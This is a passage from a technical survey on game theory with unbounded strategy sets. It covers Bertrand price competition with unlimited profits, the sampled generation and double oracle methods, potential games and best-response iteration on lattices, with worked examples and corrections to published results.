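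The proof uses that assumption to show that expected costs do not jump upwards in the limit either. They do in the polynomial game. Against y = 1, the strategy that puts probability 1/n⁴ on n costs player 1 1/n², but its limit as n grows, x = 0, costs 1.

If player 1's payoff is changed slightly, to −x² + y(x²/2 − 1), the game has an equilibrium. The penalty now outweighs the bet for every y, and x = 0 with y = 1 is an equilibrium in which player 1 receives −1. Probability can still escape to infinity, but if it carries a fixed amount of x² with it, player 1's payoff falls by at least half of that amount. The game satisfies the conditions of another theorem of Feinberg and colleagues, which guarantees an equilibrium if, roughly, large actions are penalized and payoffs are bounded on one side.

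Those conditions force one player's strategy set to be compact, but an equilibrium can exist without them. If the first player chooses any real number a, the second chooses any real number b, and the first pays the second a² − b², then both choosing 0 is an equilibrium. Feinberg and colleagues interpret this game as two teams that each pay a penalty for finishing their part of a project before or after a target date. *Nash's Existence Theorem for Non-compact Strategy Sets* (2023) similarly assumes that a particular level set is compact, rather than the strategy sets, and applies the result to two-player zero-sum games on unbounded sets.

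### Detecting that no equilibrium exists

*Nash Equilibrium Problems of Polynomials* (Nie and Tang, 2020) gives an algorithm that finds an equilibrium in single actions or shows that there is none. The algorithm first writes down polynomial equations and inequalities for the first-order conditions that every equilibrium must satisfy. It then picks a candidate that satisfies them and checks whether any player can gain by deviating. If so, it adds the condition that this deviation is not profitable, which removes the candidate but no equilibrium, and repeats. If no candidate remains, the game has no equilibrium in single actions.

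In the polynomial game, five pairs satisfy the first-order conditions:

| x | y | Player 1's payoff | Player 1's payoff from switching to x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 11 |
| 0.707 or −0.707 | 1 | −1.25 | 11 |
| 1 or −1 | 0.5 | −1 | 3.5 |

The published algorithm would have trouble at the next step, because it looks for player 1's best deviation and there is none. Nie and Tang warn that this step may be difficult when a strategy set is unbounded and the player's cost does not grow towards infinity in every direction. However, any profitable deviation gives a valid requirement, even if it is not the best one, and requiring that player 1 not gain by switching to 2 is enough alone to remove all five candidates.

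The convergence proof for the solver that searches for candidates essentially requires the set of candidates to be compact. Here that set has only five points, so it is compact even though player 1's strategy set is the whole line. But the result covers only single actions, and equilibria in which player 1 mixes must be handled with the argument about moments.

A semidefinite program like the one Parrilo used for bounded intervals would not detect the problem, because its conditions on the moments along the whole line describe the closure of the attainable set and therefore allow (1, 0, 0, 0, 1). For this game it would return these moments with y = 0 and a payoff of 0. The value is correct, but no strategy of player 1 has those moments.

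*Generalized truncated moment problems with unbounded sets* (Huang, Nie and Yuan, 2022) handles unbounded sets by adding a coordinate that makes them compact. Each number x becomes a direction in the plane, proportional to (1, x), and the direction (0, 1) represents infinity. The vector (1, 0, 0, 0, 1) then corresponds to a weight of 1 on the number 0 plus a weight of 1 on infinity. A solution with no weight on infinity gives an actual distribution, while a solution with weight there gives distributions that come as close as desired to the required moments. For the polynomial game, these are the near-equilibrium strategies. The method can prove that no distribution exists only when even the closure contains no solution, so it would not by itself prove that this game has no equilibrium.

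## Price competition with unlimited profits: a bound that removes equilibria

In the earlier games, an unbounded strategy set could leave the players without an equilibrium. The pricing game below has additional equilibria when prices are unbounded, and any limit on prices, however high, removes them.

Two sellers offer the same good, which costs them nothing to produce. Each sets a price of 0 or more, and one buyer purchases one unit from the cheaper seller, however high the price. If the prices are equal, each seller makes the sale with probability 1/2. Economists call this Bertrand competition, after Joseph Bertrand, who proposed price-setting in 1883 as an alternative to Cournot's model, in which firms choose quantities.

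The only equilibrium in single prices is for both sellers to charge 0. Neither can gain by changing its price, because a seller with a higher price sells nothing. If the prices differ, the cheaper seller can charge a little more and still make the sale. If both charge the same positive price, either can charge slightly less and win the whole sale instead of half of it. This result is called the Bertrand paradox because two sellers are enough to eliminate all profit.

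### An equilibrium for every level of profit

Choose any number k above 0, and let each seller pick a price at random so that it exceeds p with probability k/p, for every p of at least k. A seller who charges such a price p makes the sale with probability k/p and so expects p · k/p = k. A price below k always wins the sale but earns less than k. Every price from k upwards is therefore a best response, and the two strategies form an equilibrium in which each seller earns k on average. For k = 100:

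| Price | Probability that the rival charges more | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 100 |

Each seller's average price is infinite, because prices between 100 and 1,000 add about 230 to it and each further tenfold range adds the same amount. The sellers' profits are still finite, because the buyer pays the lower of the two prices. That price exceeds p with probability k²/p² and averages 2k, so each seller earns k on average.

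Baye and Morgan (1999), in *A folk theorem for one-shot Bertrand games*, proved the general result that if a monopolist's profit would have no upper limit, any positive finite payoff is possible in an equilibrium where all sellers use the same mixed strategy. The title refers to the folk theorems for repeated games, in which a very wide range of payoffs can occur in equilibrium, although the sellers here meet only once.

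If the definition of equilibrium allows infinite payoffs, there are other equilibria. Suppose each seller's price exceeds p with probability 1/√p for every p ≥ 1. Charging p then earns √p on average, and the mixed strategy has an infinite expected payoff. No deviation can improve on that, so these strategies form an equilibrium.

More competitors need not reduce profits. With three sellers, each can choose a price that exceeds p with probability √(k/p). Both rivals then charge more than p with probability k/p, as before, and each seller still earns k.

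### Why a price cap leaves only zero profit

Now suppose that no seller may charge more than *H*, and that seller 1 earns a positive amount *a* in some equilibrium. Seller 1 never charges less than *a*, because it would then earn less than *a*. Seller 2 can therefore earn almost *a* by charging slightly less than *a*, so seller 2's profit is at least *a*. Reversing the roles shows that the two profits are equal.

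Let t be the highest price in either seller's support. Both supports must reach t, because a seller who charges more than the rival ever does sells nothing. The sellers cannot both charge exactly t with positive probability, because each would gain by charging slightly less and winning the ties. So at least one of them, say seller 2, charges t with probability zero. Seller 1's chance of a sale, and so its expected profit, then shrinks to zero as its price approaches t. But seller 1 uses prices at or arbitrarily close to t, and these must earn the positive profit a. This is a contradiction, so neither seller can earn a profit. Both must then charge 0, because a seller could profit if the rival sometimes charged more than 0.

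Without a cap, there need not be a highest price t. As the price rises, the chance of a sale falls toward zero, but the higher price exactly offsets this, so the expected profit stays at k.

Jann and Schottmüller (2014), in *Correlated equilibria in homogenous good Bertrand competition*, proved that the sellers cannot avoid this result by coordinating through a correlated equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, a mediator privately recommends an action to each player, and no player gains by deviating. The recommendations can depend on each other, so players can sometimes earn more than in any Nash equilibrium.

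Suppose that the buyer in a symmetric correlated equilibrium pays prices up to 100 but never more. A seller could then charge 75 whenever the recommended price is above 75. If the rival's recommendation is below 75, the seller would have sold nothing anyway. If both recommendations are above 75, each seller would have made half of the sales and earned at most 50 on average, whereas charging 75 wins every sale. This deviation is profitable, so no such equilibrium exists. The published proof changes only recommendations between 75 and 100, so it does not cover cases where the rival's recommendation is above 100. Changing every recommendation above 75, as here, covers them.

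*A Note on Market Segmentation and Bertrand Competition* (2026) uses a similar argument for any number of sellers, who may base their prices on information about the buyers. If there is a limit on what any buyer will pay, every equilibrium gives every seller zero profit.

### What truncation misses

Whatever the cap, both sellers charge 0 in the equilibrium of the truncated game. This is also an equilibrium of the unbounded game, whereas in the polynomial game the truncated equilibria approached a pair of strategies that was not an equilibrium. But truncation misses all the equilibria with positive profits. A researcher who solved the game for higher and higher caps could wrongly conclude that charging 0 was the only equilibrium.

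Rounding prices to whole pennies, as an algorithm for finite games might require, does not recover the missing equilibria. With a cap, it is an equilibrium for both sellers to charge the same price of 0, 1 or 2 pennies, but no equilibrium earns either seller more than one penny. Suppose t is the highest price either seller ever charges, and both sometimes charge it. A seller who charges t sells only when the other also charges t, and then only half the time. Charging one penny less wins all of those sales, which is more profitable if t is above 2.

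The truncated games have ε-equilibria close to the missing equilibria. Let each seller use the same probabilities as before for prices below H, and charge exactly H with the remaining probability k/H. Any price from k up to but excluding H earns an expected profit of k. A price of H earns only k/2, because a seller charging H sells only when the other seller also charges H, and then only half the time. Each seller's expected profit is therefore k − k²/(2H), and either can gain at most k²/(2H) by deviating. With k = 100 and a cap of one million, each seller expects to earn 99.995 and can gain at most 0.005.

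For fixed k, the possible gain shrinks to zero as H grows. Searching for ε-equilibria of the truncated games, with ε shrinking as the cap rises, can therefore recover the equilibria that exact solutions miss.

### Payoffs that jump at ties

Glicksberg's existence theorem does not apply to this game even with a cap, because payoffs are not continuous. Against a rival who charges 50, a seller earns 49.99 at a price of 49.99, 25 at a price of 50, and nothing at 50.01, so the payoffs are not Lipschitz either. The seller has no best response to this rival, because any price below 50 earns less than a slightly higher price that is still below 50.

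The capped game still has an equilibrium where both prices are 0, because the jump disappears there. If both prices are close to 0, both payoffs are too, whoever makes the sale. But when the sellers have different costs, existence can depend on the rule for ties. Suppose seller 1's cost is 10 and seller 2's is 20. Both charging 20 is an equilibrium if the buyer chooses seller 1 in a tie. If ties are split equally, seller 1 would rather charge slightly less than 20, but no price below 20 is best. For this reason, Jann and Schottmüller give tied sales to the seller with the lower cost. Edwards and Routledge (2023), in *Existence and uniqueness of Nash equilibrium in discontinuous Bertrand games*, give necessary and sufficient conditions for existence and uniqueness under general rules for ties when costs are convex.

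### When profitable equilibria exist

A single buyer who pays any price is an extreme case, since in most models demand falls as the price rises. Kaplan and Wettstein (2000), in *The possibility of mixed-strategy equilibria...*, studied two sellers with the same constant unit cost c and a decreasing demand D(p), where the seller with the lower price serves all the demand. They found that equilibria other than both sellers charging c exist if and only if revenue, p · D(p), is unbounded.

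Their example has demand p^(−η), with η between 0 and 1. For η = 1/2 and c = 1, let the lowest price be 4. A seller who wins at that price sells half a unit and earns 0.5 · 3 = 1.5. A seller who wins at a price of 100 sells a tenth of a unit and earns 0.1 · 99 = 9.9. The rival must therefore charge more than 100 with probability 1.5/9.9, or about 0.15, so that both prices earn 1.5 on average. In general, each seller's price exceeds p with probability

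(highest winning profit at prices up to m) / (highest winning profit at prices up to p),

where m is the lowest price in the support and can be any number above c at which a sale is profitable. The sellers use only prices where the winning profit reaches a new high, and avoid ranges in which it dips.

The proof that unbounded revenue is necessary is similar to the argument about the cap. In any other equilibrium, both sellers use the same range of prices, no single price has positive probability, and every price in the range earns the same expected profit. The probability that the rival charges more falls to zero as the price approaches the top of the range, so the profit from winning must grow without limit to keep expected profit the same.

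Kaplan and Wettstein's formal proposition requires p · D(p) to tend to infinity, which is slightly too strong. Suppose demand is 1 at prices up to 2, then 1/2 up to 6, then 1/6 up to 24, and so on. Revenue peaks at 2, 3, 4 and so on, but falls back to about 1 after each peak. Revenue therefore does not tend to infinity, but with zero costs the formula above still gives an equilibrium. The condition in their abstract, unbounded revenue, is the correct one.

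Bounded profits are not enough to rule out positive profits if costs are not constant. Hoernig (2005), in *Bertrand Equilibria and Sharing Rules*, proves that every equilibrium has zero profits under three conditions together:

- The highest possible profit is finite.
- A seller who ties earns less than one who wins alone at the same price, whenever winning alone is profitable.
- Undercutting a profitable price by a tiny amount does not cause a sudden loss of profit.

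The second condition can fail when the cost per unit rises with output. A seller who undercuts must serve the whole market, and the extra output may cost more than it brings in. Sellers can then share the market at a profit, even if a monopolist's profit would be bounded.

### Are unlimited profits realistic?

Kaplan and Wettstein call their condition unreasonable because revenue is bounded in any conceivable market. They conclude that in realistic markets sellers set prices equal to cost, even when they can randomise their prices. *Bertrand competition in markets with fixed costs* also notes that the usual assumptions about demand rule out the profitable equilibria.

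The objection is convincing for actual markets, where buyers have limited budgets, but economists often use demand curves with unbounded revenue in their models. For example, with demand p^(−0.75) and a cost of 1 per unit, two firms that choose quantities instead of prices have a single equilibrium, with a price of 3. Someone using that model could miss that the same demand curve allows any level of profit when firms choose prices.

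A second reply uses ε-equilibria, which don't require unlimited profits. Suppose the buyer will pay at most 100, and neither seller will change strategy for a gain of 0.50 or less. Both sellers will then keep to the strategies above with k = 10, since the largest possible gain from switching is 10²/(2 · 100) = 0.50. Each earns 9.50. If both instead set fixed prices that meet the same condition, each earns at most 0.50. Small departures from exact optimisation can therefore support much larger profits when sellers randomise.

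Evidence on whether sellers behave this way is mixed. *Price Dispersion in the Lab and on the Internet* (Baye and Morgan, 2004) reports that a small amount of bounded rationality is enough to account for widely varying prices, and that models based on it fit data from two laboratory experiments well. *Verification of Bounded Rationality Models of Price Dispersion on an Online Marketplace* (Bazenkov, Glamozdina and colleagues, 2023) tests such models on 2015 prices for 30 household appliances on a Russian price-comparison site. Prices for the same product varied considerably, with a standard deviation averaging about 10.6% of the mean, but the ε-equilibrium model failed to explain the pattern. A quantal-response model, in which sellers choose more profitable prices more often but not always, did better and matched the shape of the price distribution about half the time.

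## Two players who amplify each other: searches that run away from an equilibrium

Two players each choose a real number, and player i receives

−xᵢ² + a·xᵢxⱼ,

where xⱼ is the other player's number and a is a fixed number that both players know. The first term is a cost that grows with the size of the player's own number. If a is positive, the second term rewards the players for choosing large numbers with the same sign. The pair (0, 0) is an equilibrium for every a, because a player who faces 0 receives −xᵢ² and does best with 0. In the pricing game, a limit on prices removed equilibria. Here (0, 0) is an equilibrium with or without a limit, but a step-by-step search may move away from it.

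The payoff can be rewritten as

(a²/4)·xⱼ² − (xᵢ − (a/2)·xⱼ)².

The best response is therefore (a/2)xⱼ, and a player who switches to it gains the square of the distance moved. If x₁ and x₂ are best responses to each other, then x₁ = (a²/4)x₁, so (0, 0) is the only equilibrium in single actions unless a is 2 or −2. Mixed strategies with finite averages add no equilibria, because the only best response to such a strategy is a/2 times its average.

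If a is between −2 and 2, each response is smaller in size than the number it responds to. If a is above 2 or below −2, each response is larger, so the players' numbers keep growing in size.

### The sampled generation method

Carvalho and colleagues introduced the sampled generation method to find equilibria of integer programming games. It keeps a finite list of actions for each player. The game in which players may use only the listed actions is the sampled game. The method works as follows:

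1. Start with at least one action on each player's list.
2. Find an equilibrium of the sampled game, possibly in mixed strategies.
3. Go through the players in some order. For each one, search the full strategy set for an action that gains more than ε against the others' current strategies. If no player has such an action, stop and return the equilibrium from step 2.
4. Otherwise, add the first such action to that player's list and go back to step 2.

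Step 3 checks the full game, so whatever the method returns is an ε-equilibrium of that game, but the method may never stop.

Carvalho and colleagues trace the method for a = 1, with both lists starting at 10 and player 1 checked first. They allow only nonnegative numbers, which makes no difference from this starting point.

| Actions added | Player 1 | Player 2 | Next switch | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
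| 0 | 10 | 10 | Player 1 to 5 | 25 |
| 1 | 5 | 10 | Player 2 to 2.5 | 56.25 |
| 2 | 5 | 2.5 | Player 1 to 1.25 | 14.06 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 2.5 | Player 2 to 0.625 | 3.52 |

From the second switch onwards, each gain is a quarter of the one before. After 14 additions the largest available gain is about 0.0000008, so with ε = 10⁻⁶ the method stops at roughly (0.0012, 0.0006). With ε = 0 it would never stop, because halving a positive number never gives 0. The unbounded strategy sets cause no problem here because the numbers shrink.

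### The same search when a = 4

Sankaranarayanan gives an example in which the search runs away, adapted from the supplement to the published version of the paper by Carvalho and colleagues. With a = 4, the best response is twice the other player's number. Starting from 5 on both lists, the sampled generation method proceeds like this:

| Actions added | Player 1 | Player 2 | Next switch | Gain |
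|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | Player 1 to 10 | 25 |
| 1 | 10 | 5 | Player 2 to 20 | 225 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | Player 1 to 40 | 900 |
| 3 | 40 | 20 | Player 2 to 80 | 3,600 |

The gain now quadruples with each switch, so the method never stops if ε is below 25. If both players switch at once, as in Sankaranarayanan's version, the pairs are (10, 10), (20, 20), (40, 40) and so on.

Every sampled game along this path has only one equilibrium, so the search does not run away because of an unlucky choice in step 2. A player's payoff rises with their own number until it peaks at twice the opponent's number. Player 2's smallest listed number is 5, so player 1's payoff always peaks at 10 or above, and 10 gives player 1 a higher payoff than 5. Once 5 is ruled out for player 1, player 2's payoff always peaks at 20 or above, so 20 gives player 2 a higher payoff than 5. The same reasoning rules out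 every number except the latest one on each list.

If both lists contain 0 from the start, the method can stop at once. Suppose both lists are {0, 5}. The sampled game then has three equilibria: both players choose 0, both choose 5, or each chooses 5 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise. If step 2 selects (0, 0), step 3 finds no profitable deviation anywhere on the line, and the method returns the true equilibrium. If step 2 selects (5, 5), player 1 adds 10 and the choices can begin to grow. The pair (0, 0) remains an equilibrium of every later sampled game, so the outcome depends on which equilibrium step 2 picks each time. If both lists start as {5}, the method never adds 0, because every best response to a positive number is positive.

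### Why the method finishes on bounded sets

Carvalho and colleagues prove that the sampled generation method finishes if all strategy sets are nonempty and bounded, and one of two further conditions holds.

If all variables are whole numbers, each player has finitely many actions. Each round that does not end the search adds a new action, so unless the method stops earlier, the lists eventually contain every action. The sampled game is then the full game and its equilibrium is exact, so the method works even with ε = 0.

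If the variables can take any real value, the theorem requires Lipschitz payoffs and an ε above 0. Suppose step 3 finds that player p can gain more than ε by switching to a new action x. Every action s already on p's list earns at most p's equilibrium payoff in the sampled game, since otherwise p would have switched to s. So x earns more than ε above s, and the Lipschitz condition gives

ε < u(x) − u(s) ≤ L·|x − s|.

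The new action is therefore more than ε/L away from every action on the list. A bounded set can contain only finitely many points that far apart, so the method must stop. The inequality also holds when the other players mix, because an average of payoffs with Lipschitz constant L has the same constant.

This proof's limit on the number of rounds is very loose. In the game with a = 1 and numbers from 0 to 10, the payoff changes at a rate of at most 20, so for ε = 10⁻⁶ the new actions in each list are more than 5 × 10⁻⁸ apart. The proof therefore allows about 200 million new actions in each list, but the search above added only seven to each.

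The method also needed few actions in experiments. Carvalho and colleagues tested a modified version that saves work in step 2. If a sampled game has only one equilibrium and a player adds a profitable deviation from it, every equilibrium of the next sampled game must use the new action. An equilibrium that didn't use it would also have been an equilibrium of the previous game, but the new action rules out that game's only equilibrium. The modified method therefore tries only supports that contain the newest action, and returns to an earlier sampled game if it finds no equilibrium.

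The tests included knapsack games, in which players choose projects within a budget and care which projects the others choose. In ten games with two players and ten projects, the modified method always took less than 0.1 seconds and never listed more than six actions for a player. A direct search over all affordable combinations, often around 500 per player, failed to solve two of the ten games within an hour. Step 2 was the slowest part of the larger tests.

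### Double oracle methods

A closely related family of algorithms is called double oracle, where an "oracle" is any routine that calculates a best response. McMahan, Gordon and Blum designed the original for finite two-player zero-sum games. The family includes the version from the section on polynomial payoffs, in which every player adds a best response in each round. Votroubek calls that version multiple oracle.

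As explained there, it needs only compact strategy sets and continuous payoffs to finish. The Lipschitz condition in the theorem of Carvalho and colleagues is also unnecessary, because uniform continuity gives a distance δ that can replace ε/L in the proof above.

Votroubek proves the result by a different route that also covers ε = 0. Suppose the algorithm never stops.

- By compactness, some subsequence of the sampled equilibria converges to a limit μ, and the best responses that one player adds along it converge to an action x.
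- Any action on that player's list stays there, so it does no better than the equilibrium strategy in any later sampled game. In the limit, it therefore does no better than μ.
- By continuity, the same is true of x, because x is a limit of listed actions.
- The gains from the added best responses therefore shrink to zero along the subsequence.

If ε > 0, the gains must eventually fall below ε, so the algorithm stops. If ε = 0, the algorithm may run forever, but every such limit μ is an exact equilibrium. The whole sequence may not converge, even in a two-player zero-sum game, because different subsequences may approach different equilibria.

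The argument also works if only one player adds an action in each round, because with finitely many players at least one must add infinitely many actions. It fails at the first step for a = 4, because no subsequence of 10, 20, 40, ... converges.

The search can still be slow, as in the earlier game with infinitely steep payoffs. Votroubek ran the algorithm on a Blotto game in which two players divide their forces among three fronts. The winner of each front scores the square root of the margin of victory, so winning by a tiny margin is worth far more than tying. After 140 rounds and about eight minutes, a player could still gain 0.006 by deviating.

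### A potential function without a maximum

Potential games offer another standard way to prove that players who keep improving their payoffs reach an equilibrium. In a potential game, a single function, the potential, rises whenever one player's own change raises that player's payoff. Monderer and Shapley showed in 1996 that any maximum of the potential is an equilibrium in single actions. Maximising one function is often much easier than searching for an equilibrium. In a production-planning game with three firms and 100 periods, Carvalho and colleagues needed 0.07 seconds on average to maximise the potential and 1.28 seconds with the sampled generation method.

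The game in this section has the potential

Φ(x₁, x₂) = −x₁² − x₂² + a·x₁x₂.

If only x₁ changes, the term −x₂² stays fixed and Φ changes by as much as player 1's payoff. The same holds for player 2. For a = 1, the potential is −100 at the starting pair (10, 10) and has its maximum of 0 at (0, 0). Each gain in the table raises Φ by the size of that gain, so the gains total at most 100 and must shrink toward zero.

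This gives a guarantee that does not require a bounded strategy set. If the potential never exceeds some number B and players take turns making changes that each gain more than ε, they will make fewer than (B − Φ(start))/ε changes. The guarantee holds even if best responses don't shrink. With a = 2, the best response is to copy the other player's number exactly, but Φ equals −(x₁ − x₂)², which is never positive. From (3, 7), player 1 switches to 7 and the search ends, because every pair of equal numbers is an equilibrium. If both players switched at once instead of taking turns, they would exchange 3 and 7 forever.

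For a = 4, Φ has no upper bound, since Φ(t, t) = 2t². Along the search path it takes the values 50, 75, 300, 1,200 and 4,800. Every switch raises the potential, as it should, but the search does not converge because Φ has no maximum. The equilibrium (0, 0) is a saddle point of Φ. Neither player can raise Φ from there alone, because Φ(t, 0) = −t², but they can raise it together. If both moved from 0 to 1, each would receive 3 instead of 0.

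### The truncated game

Limiting both numbers to the interval from −R to R restores a maximum of the potential, but not at (0, 0). For a = 4, a player's best response is twice the other's number, or the nearest endpoint if that value lies outside the interval. If one player chooses R, the other's best response is R, and the same is true of −R. If neither number is at an endpoint, each must be twice the other, so both are 0. The truncated game therefore has three equilibria: (0, 0), (R, R) and (−R, −R). It has no mixed equilibria, because each player has a single best response to any mixed strategy of the other.

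| Equilibrium | Payoff to each player | Largest gain from deviating in the full game |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (R, R) | 3R² | R² |
| (−R, −R) | 3R² | R² |

The two outer equilibria move with the bound and become worse approximations as it grows, yet a search is very likely to find one of them. With R = 100 and a start at (5, 5), the sampled generation method follows its earlier path to (40, 80), then moves to (100, 80) and stops at (100, 100). If players take turns responding, starting with player 1, they reach (0, 0) only if player 2 starts at exactly 0. Maximising the potential never finds (0, 0), because Φ is 0 there and 2R² at the two outer equilibria.

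The search ends at an equilibrium of the truncated game, as the termination theorem guarantees, but this need not be an equilibrium of the full game. Solving the game again with R = 200 exposes the problem, because the same search then ends at (200, 200) while the true equilibrium stays at 0. When a = 1, the only equilibrium of every truncated game is (0, 0).

### Whole numbers and larger games

Sankaranarayanan studies the same question for players who choose vectors from a lattice, which is a regular grid of points such as all vectors with whole-number entries. The players choose x and y to minimise the costs

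½xᵀQ₁x + (C₁y + d₁)ᵀx

½yᵀQ₂y + (C₂x + d₂)ᵀy.

The matrices Q₁ and Q₂ are positive definite, so each player's cost eventually rises in every direction. C₁ and C₂ describe how the players affect each other. If the players could choose any real vectors, the first player's best response would be −M₁y − Q₁⁻¹d₁, where M₁ = Q₁⁻¹C₁. Sankaranarayanan calls M₁ and M₂ = Q₂⁻¹C₂ the interaction matrices and writes them as R₁ and R₂.

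The largest singular value of a matrix is the greatest factor by which it scales the length of any vector, and for a square matrix the smallest is the least such factor. In the game with payoffs −xᵢ² + a·xᵢxⱼ, each interaction matrix is the single number −a/2, so its singular value is |a|/2, which is 1/2 for a = 1 and 2 for a = 4.

Sankaranarayanan analyses best-response iteration in which both players switch at once and the search ends when a pair of choices appears for the second time. There are two main theorems:

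- If every singular value of both interaction matrices is below 1, the search ends from every starting point.
- If every singular value of both matrices is above 1, the search diverges from all but finitely many starting points.

The singular values in the second theorem include zeros, so its condition can hold only if both players choose the same number of variables. Otherwise one of the matrices sends some nonzero vectors to zero and therefore has a zero singular value.

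The proofs are short when each player chooses a single whole number. Let r be the singular value |a|/2. The best whole number is at most 1/2 away from the best real number, so the absolute value of the response to y lies between r|y| − 1/2 and r|y| + 1/2. If r is below 1, the response to any number larger than 1/(2(1 − r)) in absolute value is smaller in absolute value than that number. Large numbers therefore shrink until they enter a fixed range, which contains finitely many pairs, so some pair must eventually repeat. If r is above 1, numbers larger than 1/(2(r − 1)) in absolute value keep growing. For a = 4 this threshold is 1/2, so the whole-number search diverges from every starting point except (0, 0).

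For vectors, the proof needs a bound on the distance between the best lattice point and the best real vector. Sankaranarayanan proves a bound that depends on Q and the lattice but not on the other player's choice. The paper derives two formulas for it, and one is too small by a factor of two. In the simplest case, where the player chooses one whole number, that formula gives 1/4, but 0.5 is 1/2 away from the nearest whole number. The other formula is correct and is enough for both theorems.

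### One singular value above 1

To show that a single large singular value can cause divergence, Sankaranarayanan uses a game in which the players' first variables have the costs

x² − 16xy and y² − ½xy,

while the other variables do not interact. The paper lists the nonzero singular values as 16 and 1/2. These are twice the correct values. The general formula has ½xᵀQx where this game has x², so Q is 2 and the definition gives 16/2 = 8 and ½/2 = 1/4. The paper's own sequence of choices agrees with the smaller values. From (4, 4), the search moves to (32, 1), (8, 8), (64, 2) and (16, 16), whereas with 16 and 1/2 the first step would lead to (64, 2). The conclusion is still correct, because one singular value is above 1, the others are below 1, and the numbers grow without limit.

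The example also shows that the individual singular values do not determine whether the search ends. Every two rounds, x is multiplied by 8 · 1/4 = 2. If the second cost were y² − 0.2xy, the factors would be 8 and 0.1, and x would shrink to 0.8 of its size every two rounds, apart from rounding. The search would then end from every starting point, even though one singular value is 8. Sankaranarayanan describes the two theorems together as necessary and sufficient conditions for the search to end, but games like this one satisfy neither condition. A sharper test is that the choices stay bounded from every starting point if all eigenvalues of M₁M₂ are below 1 in absolute value.

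### Cycles and the equilibria inside them

A search that ends when a pair of strategies repeats may have found a cycle rather than an equilibrium. In one of Sankaranarayanan's examples, the costs are x² − 0.2xy − 0.9x and y² + 0.2xy − 1.1y, and both players choose whole numbers. From (0, 0), the search moves to (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 0) and back to (0, 0). Both singular values are 0.1, so the cycle comes entirely from rounding. With real numbers, the same game has an equilibrium at (0.5, 0.5).

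The cycle still helps find an equilibrium. If the players may use only the actions in the cycle, the game is finite and has an equilibrium in which each chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability. This is also an equilibrium of the full game because each player's average choice is 0.5, so the other's ideal response is also 0.5, and 0 and 1 are equally close to it.

Without the condition on singular values, the error can be arbitrarily large. Sankaranarayanan constructs a game for each large even number N in which both players choose pairs of whole numbers. Player 1 wants to copy player 2. Player 2's best response to (0, 1) is (N, 0), and the best response to (N, 0) is (0, 1). The search cycles between these two choices, and the line between them contains no other whole-number points. In the equilibrium of the restricted game, each player uses both choices with probability 1/2. Player 2's average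 choice is then (N/2, 1/2), and player 1 would gain N²/8 (1,250 for N = 100) by switching to (N/2, 0). The paper prints N²/4, but the conclusion is the same.

If all singular values are below 1, the theorems limit the error, because the possible gain depends on the distance between the choices in a cycle, and the singular values limit that distance. For the game that cycles between 0 and 1, the formula gives an upper bound of about 5.2 on what any player can gain by deviating from the restricted equilibrium, while the true gain is 0.

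### Experiments and a conjecture that fails

Sankaranarayanan compared best-response iteration with the sampled generation method on two families of games, all with singular values below 1. In the first family, two to five retailers each set whole-number prices for three to six products.

| Retailers | Games | Mean time, best responses | Mean time, sampled generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 0.07 seconds | 0.10 seconds |
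| 3 | 100 | 0.15 seconds | 3.36 seconds |
| 4 | 20 | 0.61 seconds | None solved in 120 seconds |
| 5 | 20 | 0.75 seconds | None solved in 120 seconds |

The small difference for two retailers means little, because the paper's individual run times imply a mean of more than 0.2 seconds for best responses, not 0.07. With four or five players, the advantage of best-response iteration is far larger than this discrepancy. In 400 randomly generated games, the two methods were about equally fast with two or three players. With four players, the sampled generation method solved eight of 100 games within 500 seconds, and with five players it solved two. Best-response iteration solved all of these games except a few where numerical errors stopped both methods, and its median time was about five to six seconds.

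A likely reason is that the sampled generation method has to solve a finite game in every round, which becomes much harder as the number of players grows. Best-response iteration solves at most one such game, after it finds a cycle. The comparison covers only games in which best-response iteration is certain to end, not games in which it diverges.

In every solved game, the equilibrium restricted to the cycle was an equilibrium of the full game, up to an error of about 10⁻⁶. Sankaranarayanan therefore conjectured that this always holds when all singular values are below 1. A small game shows that the conjecture is false. Let both players choose whole numbers, with payoffs

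−x² + 1.8xy + 0.5x and −y² − 1.8xy + 9.5y.

Both singular values are 0.9. Player 1's best response is the whole number closest to 0.9y + 0.25, and player 2's is the one closest to 4.75 − 0.9x. From (0, 0), the search moves to (0, 5), (5, 5), (5, 0) and back to (0, 0). If both players may choose only 0 or 5, in the only equilibrium each chooses them with equal probability and has an expected payoff of 0. But each player's average choice is 2.5, so the other's best response before rounding is also 2.5. Either player can therefore raise their expected payoff to 6 by choosing 2 or 3.

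The full game has an equilibrium, in which each player chooses 2 or 3 with equal probability. A search from (2, 2) cycles through those numbers and finds it. The game therefore has two cycles, and the starting point determines whether the search finds an equilibrium.

The conjecture holds if each player chooses one whole number and both singular values are below 1/2. The limit on the size of a cycle then allows only neighbouring whole numbers, so no better number can lie between them. Above 1/2 it can fail. For example, if the best responses are the whole numbers closest to 0.6y + 0.4 and 1.6 − 0.6x, the search from (0, 0) cycles between 0 and 2, and both players would gain 1 by choosing 1 instead. The gaps can become much wider as the singular values approach 1. At 0.99, the search can cycle between 0 and 99, and a player can gain 2,450 by choosing a number in the middle. Such wide cycles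 require singular values close to 1 and suitable rounding, which may be why none appeared in the experiments.

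## Many firms choosing output: an equilibrium that best responses miss

In Cournot competition, firms choose how much of the same good to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose n firms each pay c per unit and sell at a price of A minus total output Q. Firm i, which produces qᵢ, then earns

qᵢ(A − c − Q).

Each firm may choose any output from 0 upwards. The game has exactly one equilibrium for any number of firms, but if there are more than two and they all switch to best responses at once, they almost never reach it. In the game of two players who amplify each other, the search diverged because each response was larger than the choice it responded to. Here a firm changes its output by only half as much as a rival does, but the search fails because many firms react to the same surplus or shortage at once.

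A firm's best response is to produce half the difference between A − c and its rivals' total output, or 0 if that difference is negative. If all n firms produce the same amount q, then q = (A − c − (n − 1)q)/2, so q = (A − c)/(n + 1). With five firms and A − c = 12, each firm produces 2 and earns 4 in equilibrium.

### Cutting off outputs that always lose money

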